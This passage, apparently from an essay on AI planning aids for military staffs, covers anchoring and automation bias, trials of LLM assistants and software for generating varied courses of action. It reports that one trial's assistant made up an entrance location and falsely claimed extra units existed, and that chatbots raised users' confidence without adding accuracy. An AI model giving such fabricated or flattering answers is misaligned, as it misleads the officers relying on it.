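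One observed game cannot show how often this happens. Wilcox and Metcalf do not give the exact prompt, say which resource ran short, or report how long a team without Donovan took to find a comparable flaw. Human planners also overlook resource limits, and thirty minutes may be a normal time to notice. The remark came from one player, and Wilcox and Metcalf do not say whether the others agreed. To measure the effect, researchers would have to give many teams the same flawed plan, tell half that it came from software and half that it came from a colleague, and time how long each took to abandon it. A third group without any plan would show how much of the delay came from having a first suggestion at all.

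### Airline pilots and a bad route

An older experiment comes closer to that design. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute aircraft in flight around storms. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying experience. Ten had to sketch their own routes on a map while the computer calculated fuel and arrival times. Another ten could also ask the computer for a route that met limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had both of these tools, and the computer also displayed a suggested route as soon as the problem appeared.

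All 30 pilots worked through the same four flights. On the third, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer's first suggestion was poor because the program treated the weather forecast as certain. The suggested route passed to the east, between two severe thunderstorms that could merge, and a western route was safer.

| Flight | Result | Sketching only | Suggestion on request | Automatic suggestion |
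|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: Portland to Northbrook | Chose the computer's route | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| First: Portland to Northbrook | Worked out routes on both sides of the storm | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Third: Cheyenne to San Antonio | Chose the computer's poor route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Third: Cheyenne to San Antonio | Worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

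On the third flight, four times as many pilots chose the bad route when it appeared automatically as when they had to sketch their own. But the groups were small, and if the tool's design made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about 15 per cent of the time.

Nine of the ten pilots who saw the automatic suggestion still worked out alternatives. Several drew the western route, noticed moderate turbulence on its last third and rejected it, then returned to the computer's route without examining the weather around it as critically. One of them later told the researchers that he preferred the western route. These pilots treated the computer's route as the default, and an alternative had to be free of faults to replace it.

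A staff might consider other options and still choose a plan badly. A commander would learn more by asking whether the staff judged the software's plan by the same standards as the alternatives than by asking whether it considered any alternatives.

The first flight is more relevant to the range of plans. The computer's route was reasonable, and 18 of the 20 pilots who could get suggestions chose it. Most of the pilots who sketched their own routes kept further from the storm. They had to plan one leg at a time, so they zoomed in at the point where the route turned south and saw how close it would come to the bad weather. The other pilots mostly looked at the whole route on a national map, where it seemed fine.

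Working without suggestions also had disadvantages. On the second flight, four of the ten sketching pilots went south into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 per cent more fuel. Nearly everyone with access to suggestions went north. On the third flight, one sketching pilot went all the way around the storms and used 24 per cent more fuel than the western route needed. On the fourth, where there were few plausible routes, the tool's design made little difference.

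The researchers later added 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* reports that an early suggestion affected both how people assessed the situation and which solution they chose. In a headquarters, an early suggestion to pursue the enemy could likewise make officers more willing to believe that the enemy is withdrawing.

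### Better ideas that are more alike

The 18 pilots who chose the same route each made a reasonable choice, but as a group they produced almost no variety. Experiments on creative work have found a similar pattern. In a 2024 study by Lee and Chung, people who used ChatGPT to think of gifts, toys and new uses for household objects came up with ideas that judges rated as more creative. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a later analysis of the same data, which found that the ideas were less diverse as a set. In the most extreme case, the design of a toy, only 6 per cent of the ideas produced with ChatGPT were unlike any other in the set, compared with 100 per cent of those produced without it. A 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, cited in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), also found that AI improved individual creativity but reduced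 collective diversity.

A staff that needs only one good plan might prefer a varied set even if its average is lower. Suppose five officers each write a plan, and the plans' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 points and a standard deviation of 15. The best of the five will score about 67 on average. Now suppose an assistant raises the average to 55 but reduces the standard deviation to 8. The typical plan is better, but the best of five scores only about 64 on average. The assistant would have to raise the average to about 58 for the best plan to be as good as before.

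This reasoning assumes less variety in approach also means less variation in quality, which the experiments on toys and gifts do not establish. It also assumes the staff can recognise the best plan. If they chose at random, the higher average would matter more.

How people use an assistant seems to affect how similar their ideas become. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) compared an assistant that asked people questions about their ideas with one that made suggestions and one that took the lead. The researchers measured how far each person's idea was from the average idea before and after using the model. Ideas moved closer together when the model made suggestions or led, but not when it asked questions. The analysis was exploratory, and because it used embeddings, shared wording could account for part of the result.

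A brigade could apply the same distinction. If five planners each ask an assistant for a crossing plan, it may suggest the southern bridge to all of them. If the assistant instead asks each planner what would make the plan fail, their answers will depend more on what they know about engineering, artillery or supply.

### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Military training may reduce automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 young adults with some university education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, some of it wrong, from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer.

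In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Those percentages are based on all such trials, including those in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and accuracy in practice rounds, they estimated rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. Cadets were also almost twice as likely to change their answer when they were told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing.

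The cadets took the test in 2025 and the public took it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, so training may not explain the whole gap. The task also had only two possible answers, so it shows whether people follow a wrong identification but not whether a suggested plan limits the other plans they think of.

The opposite error is algorithm aversion, or rejecting correct advice from a machine. Kahn and colleagues report that this happened in about 45 per cent of trials in both groups, but the figure is probably too high. They write that they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer. Yet their total for cadets, 516 trials, is close to the roughly 524 easier rounds (236 × 5 × 4/9) in which cadets would have received any AI advice, whether or not it contradicted them. The 45 per cent may therefore include many trials in which people were already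 right and had no reason to switch.

Rejecting a machine's advice can still be deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected a correct identification from its Aegis system in 1988 and shot down an Iranian airliner. Deferring to a machine is sometimes the right choice. Kahn (2025) points out in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer is more reliable than they are.

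Flight computers earn trust over thousands of similar launches, but a planning assistant has no such record. An assistant that is usually right may also leave its users less prepared for its mistakes. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied.

Chatbots can also strengthen an idea that the user already had. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reports a Princeton study from February 2026 in which a popular chatbot's default replies made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. An assistant that does this makes it harder for an officer to abandon their own first idea. The article also describes Wharton research in which people relied on an AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong.

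### Trials of planning assistants

Few trials have tested a planning assistant with people doing a military task, and these have mostly measured speed, performance or user opinion. *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most carefully controlled trials, which the simulation company CAE ran with Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). The ten participants were CAE employees with no military experience.

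Each participant guarded a simulated site in ten-minute sessions, using a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. Each session had either five threats, one after another, or fourteen that could overlap. Participants did both versions with and without an assistant built on OpenAI models, in varying order. The assistant displayed a recommended next step, such as which unit to send, and answered typed questions.

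| Result with fourteen threats | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 84% | 67% |
| Threats resolved | 42% | 41% |
| Average time before investigating a threat | 73 seconds | 73 seconds |

The assistant did not improve speed or outcomes, and participants investigated about two fewer threats when they had it. Eye tracking showed that they spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant's text and watched the simulation less, which may explain these results. They asked it only around one detailed question per session.

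Most of the system's advice seemed credible to the researchers, but it gave a made-up location for the main entrance. When a participant asked whether more armed units were available, it answered yes, although there was only one. It also had no information on where the units were, which limited its ability to set priorities. Price and colleagues note that the task may have been too simple for anyone to need help.

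The trial measured speed and quality of performance, but not the range of plans. The assistant recommended one next step at a time, so it could not have widened a set of options as a staff would need. It is also hard to say whether anyone was anchored, because the low rate of questions means people may have ignored much of the advice.

*Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes the use of a language model tool under more realistic conditions. A few students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College had the tool during four planning exercises in 2024–25. The evidence comes from surveys and the vendor's usage records. Students used the tool most during mission analysis and less as planning went on. They turned to it more readily outside their own specialty. An Army artillery officer, for example, was much keener to use it when he had to plan supply or information operations.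 When students worked in larger teams with a specialist for each subject, they tended to ask each other instead.

These exercises did not measure speed, plan quality or how much the plans differed. Users who persisted into the later steps reported better answers, but they may have been the most skilled or enthusiastic.

A staff most needs new ideas during mission analysis, which Chapa and Cantu regard as the step where language models help most. A suggestion made then can also do the most to shape what follows, because the staff has not yet developed any plans of its own. Officers working outside their specialty will find it hardest to notice a plausible mistake.

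Army trials leave the same gap. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a trial at the Command and General Staff College that compared a staff of 14 students with a team of two students using AI agents. The trial covered only mission analysis, so it ended before either team developed a course of action. In another experiment described in Small Wars Journal, one officer with a language model produced guidance in several fields outside the officer's expertise. Intelligence and executive summaries that had rarely exceeded three pages grew to an average of 20. The added detail may help a commander, but someone has to check it, and a staff that replaces several officers with one has fewer people to do so.

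### First ideas without a machine

Staffs fixed on early plans long before they had software. In the flight-planning experiment, the only sketching pilot who chose the dangerous eastern route had received no suggestion. He picked each leg by asking which next point looked safest, which led him between the two storms. Afterwards he, too, said that the western route was clearly better. A staff can make the same mistake if it commits to a crossing point early and then solves each later problem around it.

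An early idea can also be good. Gary Klein, an American psychologist, studied experienced fire commanders in the 1980s and found that they seldom compared several options. They recognised the kind of fire they faced and thought of an action that usually worked. They imagined carrying it out, and changed it or chose another only if they foresaw a problem. Klein and his colleagues later found that the first moves skilled chess players thought of were usually good.

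If this holds for experienced officers, making them produce three or more plans could waste time they need to refine the first. There would also be less reason to judge software by how varied its plans are, since an expert with one sound plan may not need alternatives.

Klein's findings apply best where experts have had many chances to learn. In a 2009 paper, he and Kahneman agreed that intuition is reliable only in a fairly regular environment that gives people practice and feedback. A fire commander may see hundreds of fires and learn within minutes whether a decision worked. But an officer may never have commanded a brigade at a defended river crossing, and the enemy has reason to make each crossing different from earlier ones.

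Klein's commanders came up with their plan themselves and knew which features of the fire had prompted it, so they could tell when those features changed. An officer who receives a finished plan from a machine has to work out what it depends on. The commanders also tested each idea in their minds before acting, a step the War College team seems to have left until thirty minutes into the game.

An assistant can help with that step. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, published an account of a brigade staff whose executive officer had an AI tool write difficult questions for a planning meeting. One was what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early. A tired staff could easily miss such a question, and officers can answer it without accepting a plan from the machine. The brigade staff made little use of AI when developing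 its courses of action. The account does not compare the brigade's plans with those of a staff that had no such questions, so the benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

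## Software that produces different plans and shows its limits

Designers of planning software noticed in the 1990s that a computer search tends to return the same plan repeatedly. *FOX-GA* (Hayes and Schlabach, 1998) describes a planner that helps a brigade staff plan an attack on an enemy battalion. It uses a genetic algorithm, which combines and alters the better plans in each generation. Left alone, such an algorithm tends to finish with nearly identical plans, but officers wanted to choose between plans with different strengths and weaknesses.

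### FOX-GA and its families of plans

FOX-GA writes each plan as a string of 36 ones and zeros. The string records ten properties, including how the attacking units line up along the available routes, when they may bypass the enemy and how the commander uses the reserve. This code can represent about 45 billion valid plans. The program evaluated 3,000 plans a minute on a 1990s workstation, so trying them all would have taken about 28 years.

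FOX-GA tests each plan in six simulated battles, one against each of six scripted enemy plans. The simulator estimates losses from force ratios. The plan's score in each battle depends on the surviving strength of both sides and, if the user chooses, on the ground gained. FOX-GA averages the six scores, which favours plans that cope with several enemy plans.

To keep the plans varied, the program changes how plans survive from one generation to the next. Two parent plans produce two new ones, and only two of these four survive: the plan with the highest score and the best plan from a different family.

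Suppose the four plans at the river are three attacks over the southern bridge, scoring 91, 90 and 88, and a crossing at the ford, scoring 80. Keeping the two plans with the top scores would leave only bridge attacks. FOX-GA keeps the highest-scoring bridge attack and the ford crossing, so later generations can still improve the ford plan.

Experts defined the families of plans in advance. Two plans belong to the same family if their units line up in the same way along the routes. Other genetic algorithms find their own groupings, but Hayes and Schlabach feared that officers would not understand those groupings. Officers could recognise the families defined by experts at a glance on a map.

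The program can protect only the differences that the experts listed. Two plans with the same formation count as one family even if one commits the reserve at once and the other holds it until evening. Like the Swedish planner, FOX-GA also cannot propose an action that its code cannot express.

Hayes and Schlabach compared FOX-GA with a simpler search that starts from random plans and improves each one in small steps. The simpler search found plans in 45 families and FOX-GA in only 23, but FOX-GA's plans scored higher within any family. Hayes and Schlabach preferred the smaller set of higher-scoring plans, which is reasonable for a program that shows officers only 10 to 20 plans, from which they pick three to five to develop. But the scores come from force ratios and six scripted enemies, so a family that scores badly in the simulator could still contain a good plan.

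### Keeping the best plan of every kind

Quality-diversity search reserves a place for every family, whereas FOX-GA only makes each pair of survivors different. Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced its best-known version, MAP-Elites, in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The designer chooses a few features that matter and divides the possible plans into a grid, with one cell for each combination of features. The program keeps the best plan it has found in each cell.

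For the brigade at the river, the grid might use the crossing point and the time of the attack. The scores here are invented.

| Crossing | Night | Dawn | Midday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern bridge | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Northern bridge | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Ford | 0.82 | 0.74 | empty |

The program picks a plan from the grid, changes it slightly and simulates the result. Suppose it takes the night attack over the southern bridge and moves the main force to the ford. The new plan scores 0.83, which is higher than the plan in the cell for a night crossing at the ford, so it replaces that plan. The program discards a new dawn attack over the southern bridge that scores 0.90, because that cell already holds a plan that scored 0.91.

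A plan in one cell can therefore lead to a good plan in another. Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, compares this to using stepping stones. The commander also learns how far each alternative falls below the best plan. Here the ford at night falls 0.08 below it, which may be acceptable in exchange for surprise. The empty cell is also informative, although it could mean either that a midday crossing at the ford is impossible or that the search has not found one.

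*AI and Wargaming* (2020) recommends the method for wargames that explore a range of outcomes, and game researchers have used it to produce players with different styles. The paper also suggests searching for plans that are best in different ways, such as having the fewest casualties or using the least fuel. Plans with different results may still take a similar approach, such as using the same bridge.

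The grid has the same weakness as FOX-GA's families. *Exploring open-ended gameplay features with Micro RollerCoaster Tycoon* (2021) notes that most quality-diversity methods require people to choose the features by hand, and it names two exceptions. One of them, AURORA, derives the features from the statistical pattern in the solutions. This method could reveal a difference nobody had thought of, but it could also build the grid around the length of the artillery barrage if that happened to vary most.

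Adding features also multiplies the number of cells. Five features with four values each make 1,024 cells. If each cell needs 100 simulations, a planner that runs ten simulations a second will take nearly three hours, and one as fast as FOX-GA will take 34 minutes.

Nikolaidis uses the same search to find varied situations in which a robot fails, by rewarding the search when the robot does badly. A headquarters could keep its own plan unchanged and search for different enemy moves that defeat it. Nikolaidis also repairs invalid results by making the smallest change that satisfies every rule. In a planning tool, this could save a plan like the earlier southern attack, which narrowly failed to meet a fuel limit.

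A plan can also do well only because the search has adapted it to the simulator's opponents. *DEI* (2026), which applies quality-diversity search to small programs that fight each other in a computer's memory, checks for this by testing the results on human-written opponents that it kept out of the search. Military planners could hold back some enemy plans for a final test.

### Measuring how much plans differ

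To compare two planning tools, a headquarters needs a number for the diversity of a set. A common choice is the average pairwise difference:

*D* = Σ *d*(*i*, *j*) / (*k*(*k* − 1)/2)

Here *k* is the number of plans, *d*(*i*, *j*) is the difference between plans *i* and *j*, and the sum covers every pair. The divisor is the number of pairs. In the example below, *d* is the share of listed features on which two plans differ.

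| Feature | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | Southern bridge | Southern bridge | Ford |
| Time | Dawn | Noon | Night |
| Opening | Artillery barrage | Artillery barrage | Smoke screen |
| Aim | Storm the town | Storm the town | Cut the road behind it |

Plans A and B differ on one feature out of four, so their difference is 0.25. Plan C differs from each of the others on all four, so the difference is 1 for both of those pairs. The average difference is (0.25 + 1 + 1) / 3, or 0.75.

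The diversity score depends heavily on which features the program compares. Suppose it lists seven: the crossing, the aim, the leading battalion, the minute of departure, the length of the barrage, the site of the field hospital and the radio frequency. Three attacks that all storm the town over the southern bridge but differ on the other five features have a diversity of 5/7, or 0.71. Three plans with different crossings and aims but the same five details score 2/7, or 0.29. A program that maximised this score would choose the first set, even though its plans are nearly the same.

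Ghasemi, Crafts and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Plans are Better than One*, warn that trivial differences can produce high diversity scores unless the description of each plan captures what matters. Their own method searches for a set with a high value of

average quality + λ × average pairwise difference

The number λ sets how much quality the user will give up for variety. In the earlier example of the column heading for a port, the three northern attacks averaged 0.90, and a mixed set with one plan of each kind averaged 0.87. If the northern set has a diversity of 0.25 and the mixed set 0.80, the mixed set ranks higher for any λ above about 0.05. Someone still has to choose λ, and a staff that has never seen the mixed set may not know how much quality to give up for it.

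An average can also hide repetition. If a set of ten plans contains five copies each of two completely different plans, 25 of the 45 pairs join different plans, so the average difference is 0.56. Ten distinct plans that each differ from the others on half the features average only 0.50, although they give the commander ten options instead of two.

### GenCOA and twenty plans for a hundred tasks

A measure based on the shortest connecting network handles copies better. If each plan is a village and the difference between two plans is the length of the road between them, the score is the total length of the shortest road network that connects every village. The score is 1 for the five copies each of two plans, because a copy adds no distance, and 4.5 for the ten distinct plans.

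Poddar, Esfahani and colleagues (2025) use this measure in *Automated Generation of Diverse Courses of Actions for Multi-Agent Operations*. Their system, GenCOA, divides 100 tasks among two to five agents, which could be human crews or robots. Each task has a location and a deadline. The system uses a genetic algorithm to assign tasks to agents in each of 20 plans. The algorithm rewards variety between the plans and a good match between agents and tasks. A trained neural network then puts each agent's tasks in order.

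The network completed nearly as many tasks as an optimiser, with an average gap of about 4 per cent. With two agents, it took 0.12 seconds per plan, compared with 48 for the optimiser. The genetic algorithm is the slow part, taking 25 minutes to allocate the tasks for 20 plans with two agents and up to 50 minutes with five. That might suit a brigade with a night to prepare, but not an air crew with three minutes per problem.

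With two agents, GenCOA's genetic algorithm raised diversity by about 10 per cent over the best random allocations it began with. The modest gain is understandable, since two random ways of dividing tasks between two agents already differ on about half of the tasks. Its plans also completed more tasks than plans with random allocation.

GenCOA's plans differ in who does each task and in what order. Every plan assigns all 100 tasks, so none leaves out a task as not worth doing. No enemy reacts to the plans. If two agents were identical, swapping all their tasks would make a plan look very different without changing anything in practice.

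### COA-Bench and an enemy that gets to choose

*Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) presents COA-Bench, a benchmark that includes an opponent. The benchmark contains 50 artificial scenarios of five kinds, such as stopping ships at sea and evacuating civilians. Simple programs build plans for a Blue side and a Red side from lists of actions. COA-Bench scores each plan for effectiveness, cost and risk, and a simple combat model estimates who wins.

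Blue won 92 per cent of the time when Red produced one response, and 82 per cent when Red generated eight and used the one with the highest quality score. Blue's plans were the same in both tests, so a plan can look strong simply because the software tried few enemy responses.

Red's eight candidates had an average diversity score of 0.682. But only about two were Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other candidate was at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. By the benchmark's standards, a commander choosing among the eight would usually have had about two serious options. The other six might still have been useful for surprise, which the benchmark does not score.

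Vidra and colleagues also tested a council with five Blue roles: manoeuvre, intelligence, cyber, supply and protection. Each role proposed a plan, and a red team attacked it with four responses. A judge then picked two plans, added measures against the strongest criticism, and chose the winner from the original and revised plans. Diversity rose from 0.571 among the original proposals to 0.644 after revision, and the judge chose a revised plan in 76 per cent of scenarios.

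The gain in performance was small. The council scored 0.509 on a scale of Blue's advantage, where 0.5 means both sides' plans are equally good. The ordinary plan scored 0.490 against four Red responses, which is the closer comparison, and 0.485 against eight. Blue's win rate with the council was 82 per cent, no better than with the ordinary plan against eight responses. The revisions also did not clearly reduce the pressure from Red's best response.

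COA-Bench used no language model, and its scores come from rules that Vidra and colleagues wrote. It is therefore more useful for showing how to test a planner than for predicting how well a council of language models would plan.

### Asking a language model for several plans at once

A language model asked for one plan tends to give the most typical one. Its answers can be more varied if the user asks for a range of plans, because the model then has to produce a typical range rather than a single typical plan. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ask the model for five answers, each with a probability. The user can also ask for unlikely answers, each with a probability below 10 per cent.

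In creative writing, this method gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for one answer at a time. Zhang and colleagues also had people rate how much the two answers in each pair differed, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| A list of answers | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| A list with probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

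For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found something similar for simple questions with many right answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, it covered 93 per cent of the right ones if simply asked for all of them, and 87 per cent if it also had to state probabilities. Stating probabilities seems to help more with poems and stories. A military plan is closer in length to a story than to a one-word answer, but nobody has yet shown that the benefit carries over to plans.

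Zhang and colleagues report that both kinds of list reduced writing quality, although less so in larger models. Asking the model to reason first, or to add five more answers in a later turn, avoided the loss and improved quality in larger models. Very long lists made the answers worse. On factual questions, the extra variety did not reduce accuracy.

A staff should not read the stated probabilities as chances of success, because they might instead reflect how often people have written about each way of attacking across a river. In a similar case, when Claude Sonnet 4 was asked about American states, the probabilities it gave closely followed how often each state appeared in a large collection of training text.

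A staff also should not ask the model to make a random choice. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tests corrections for models' failure to sample randomly. One correction is a prompt telling the model that it has chosen the digit 3 in 94.5 per cent of 200 attempts and asking it to do better. A brigade that wants to attack by the northern road half the time would be better off tossing a coin.

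Each additional answer from a model eventually adds fewer new ideas. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) sampled between 1 and 200 answers from a small Qwen model and found that diversity grew more slowly as the number of answers increased. Diversity levelled off later when the model reasoned in a randomly chosen language for each answer. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* also reports that methods for varying a small set of answers soon start to produce repeats.

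The user can also divide the possible answers into groups and ask for some from each, which statisticians call stratified sampling. *SimpleStrat* reports that this covered up to five times as many valid answers on a set of questions. The brigade could request one plan for each combination of crossing and time of day, much as MAP-Elites fills its grid. Like the grid, this method would miss plans in any group that nobody listed.

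Some researchers doubt that prompting is enough. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* examined book reviews and computer code, and found that simple changes to sampling or prompts did not restore the lost variety. Even in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, one preference-trained model recovered only about two thirds of its base version's diversity, up from the 24 per cent it kept when asked for one answer at a time.

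### Opposed roles and different models

Giving several copies of a model opposing roles can also widen the range of plans. One copy might plan the attack, another argue for delay, and a third play the enemy. But a role in the prompt may not change what the model chooses, as was the case with the simulated pacifists and sociopaths in the Taiwan wargame.

Roles will probably work better if each one receives different information. One copy of the model, acting as a supply planner, could receive only the fuel and ammunition figures, while another, playing the enemy, could receive the map from the other side of the river. The software would also have to record objections that the final plan left unresolved. Otherwise a judge could merge three plans into one and remove the disagreement between the roles.

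Adding a second model can make a plan that the first rarely proposes much more likely to appear. In the earlier example of the three river plans, a model that proposes the ford 7 per cent of the time has a 52 per cent chance of including it at least once in ten drafts. If five of the ten drafts come from a second model that proposes the ford 70 per cent of the time, the chance rises above 99 per cent. If the second model has the same probabilities as the first, the chance stays at 52 per cent.

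Jiang and colleagues warn that groups of models may offer little real diversity when they share training data and methods. A headquarters can check this before it pays for a second model by giving both models the same past exercises and counting the approaches that only one produces. It may also find that different models suit different problems. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* proposes a router, a program that selects which model to use.

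### Letting the software answer "unknown"

Having different plans does not help if the software's assessment of the enemy is wrong. One simple safeguard is to have the software return "unknown" whenever no explanation of the enemy's behavior reaches a set probability.

In the earlier example of thirty vehicles leaving the town, the model put the probability of withdrawal at 82 per cent. With a threshold of 90 per cent, the screen would show "unknown", and the staff would have a reason to send a drone. But a model can also assign a probability that is much too high. The 99.9 per cent in the earlier example of the eighty-vehicle convoy would pass almost any threshold.

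Another version reserves some probability for explanations that are not on the list. If "something else" starts with 10 per cent, withdrawal falls from 82 to 74 per cent, the flank attack from 11 to 10 and the faked withdrawal from 7 to 6. New evidence can then raise the reserved share. Suppose a drone sees red crosses on most of the vehicles. If the chance of seeing this is 5 per cent under each listed explanation and 50 per cent under "something else", the probability of "something else" rises from 10 to 53 per cent.

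The 50 per cent figure is the weak point because an engineer has to guess it. Training examples can't supply it, since nobody knows what "something else" will look like. If the guess is low, the probability of the unlisted explanation will stay low whatever the drone detects.

Letting software answer "unknown" also has a practical drawback. War is full of unclear situations, so cautious software may give that answer during the hours when a commander most wants help. Officers may then lower the confidence threshold until the software stops giving it. If the screen also shows what would settle the question, such as a look at the wood beside the river, officers can act to resolve the uncertainty.

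### Warnings of unfamiliar input

Software can also compare each new case with its training data and warn the user when they differ. Suppose past convoys averaged 20 vehicles, with a standard deviation of 6, and the software warns about any convoy more than three standard deviations from the average. It would warn about a convoy of 80 vehicles, which is ten standard deviations above the average, but not about one of 30.

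A good detector has to check combinations as well as single measurements. Forty vehicles and a speed of 60 kilometres an hour may each be normal, but forty vehicles crossing a marsh at that speed would suggest a decoy or a faulty sensor.

As with the Patriot's missile warnings, most of the detector's warnings will be false if unfamiliar reports are rare. If five of 10,000 daily reports are unfamiliar and the detector catches all five but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, fewer than one warning in twenty will be correct. Officers will soon learn to ignore the warnings. Combining those that concern the same event, or showing only those that could change the plan, would leave officers fewer to read.

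A warning also doesn't show the user what has changed. An enemy who knows which patterns the software treats as normal can imitate them to avoid triggering a warning. A perfect decoy gun, for example, would trigger none because it would look familiar. The software also cannot detect when a familiar sign, such as radio silence, takes on a new meaning.

### Switching assumptions on and off

A program can help more when the enemy has changed if it shows which assumptions it relies on. Hayes, Larson and Ravinder, in *Weasel*, describe a companion to FOX-GA that lists possible enemy plans. They had watched intelligence analysts at work and found that even experts overlooked relevant enemy plans. Some had fixed on an unspoken assumption and forgotten to question it when the situation changed.

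Weasel displays its assumptions as boxes that the analyst can tick. One assumption is that the enemy will cover every route with defending units. While its box is ticked, Weasel lists only enemy plans that meet it. If the analyst clears the box, Weasel also lists plans that leave a route open. The analyst passes the list to FOX-GA, which searches for friendly plans that do well against those enemy plans.

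If the software assumes that the enemy guards every crossing on the river, a plan to slip across an undefended ford will never look attractive. Clearing the box for that assumption could bring the plan back into consideration, and the staff could then check whether anyone is guarding the ford.

Weasel searches for likely enemy plans, those that fit the current intelligence and the chosen assumptions. It does not help with dangerous plans that fall outside them, although NATO also asks staffs to consider the most dangerous enemy course of action. Hayes and colleagues knew of no efficient way to search for these. They also warn that results are brittle when something the program does not model affects the answer, so an analyst who unchecks every assumption on the screen may still rely on one that is not listed.

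### Changing the numbers to see whether the ranking holds

Staff can test fixed parameters in a similar way, for example by running the Swedish planner with several combat values, as suggested earlier. If the same plan ranks first each time, an error in that value matters little. If the ranking changes, it is worth collecting better information about the value.

In GenCOA, Poddar and colleagues ranked 20 plans for five agents, then slowed some of the journeys. In the mildest test, they made travel 5 per cent slower on a random 5 per cent of the links between tasks. In the harshest, both figures were 20 per cent. The best plan stayed first until the harshest test, when it fell to second behind a plan from the lower half of the original ranking. A screen that showed only the top three would probably have left out the new leader.

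Poddar and colleagues also removed links completely, and at least one of the 20 plans remained usable with up to 5 per cent of the links gone. This supports having several plans, but they did not compare the varied set with 20 similar plans. They leave the connection between diversity and robustness to later work.

Testing every combination of parameter values quickly becomes impractical. Ten parameters with three values each make 59,049 combinations. At 456 seconds per search, the Swedish planner's average with ten platoons, testing them all would take about 312 days. Changing one parameter at a time takes only 21 searches and less than three hours, but it would miss a case in which two small errors, each harmless alone, together reverse the ranking.

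A test can also give false comfort if the parameter it varies does nothing. Vidra and colleagues found this in their own benchmark, COA-Bench. Changing the setting for how a scenario was framed had exactly no effect on the plans, because the program stored the setting without using it. A staff might have concluded that framing did not affect its plans. After the repair, the same change moved the result by 0.066. An effect of exactly zero should therefore prompt someone to check the code.

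Changing the scoring rule can affect which plan software selects as much as changing the facts. When COA-Bench scored Red's responses on a mixture of quality and agreement with doctrine, instead of quality alone, it chose a different response in 56 per cent of scenarios.

### Plans that do well under many assumptions

If the staff cannot settle which assumption is right, it can look for a plan that does reasonably well under all of them. Suppose the garrison's strength is uncertain, and the planner gives these scores.

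| Plan | Weak garrison (20% likely) | Expected garrison (60% likely) | Strong garrison (20% likely) | Weighted average | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern bridge | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.40 | **0.80** | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Ford | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.66 | **0.15** |
| Cut the road | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 | **0.68** | 0.27 |

Regret is the gap between a plan's score and the best score available under the same assumption. If the garrison is strong, the bridge attack scores 0.40 and the best option, the road-cutting plan, scores 0.72, so the bridge attack has a regret of 0.32.

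Each rule leads to a different plan. The bridge has the best average score, cutting the road has the best worst-case score, and the ford has the lowest maximum regret. No rule is correct in every situation. A commander with reserves nearby might accept the risk at the bridge, while one leading the last brigade in the region might not. If the software applies one rule without showing it, the commander doesn't get to make that choice.

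These rules protect only against the cases somebody entered. FOX-GA's average covers six enemy plans, and a seventh might defeat the plan with the best average. A worst-case rule can also let a single far-fetched case determine the choice. If someone adds a garrison three times the expected size, every attack may look hopeless and the software may recommend staying on the near bank.

Selecting plans for robustness can also narrow the options. Software that selects the five most robust plans may return five cautious versions of the ford crossing, since plans that share an approach tend to cope with the same problems. An enemy could learn to expect that caution. In the example, each plan ranks first under one of the rules, so a screen could show all three with the conditions that favour them: the bridge if the garrison is no stronger than expected, the road if it is strong, and the ford if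 the brigade cannot find out the garrison's strength in time.

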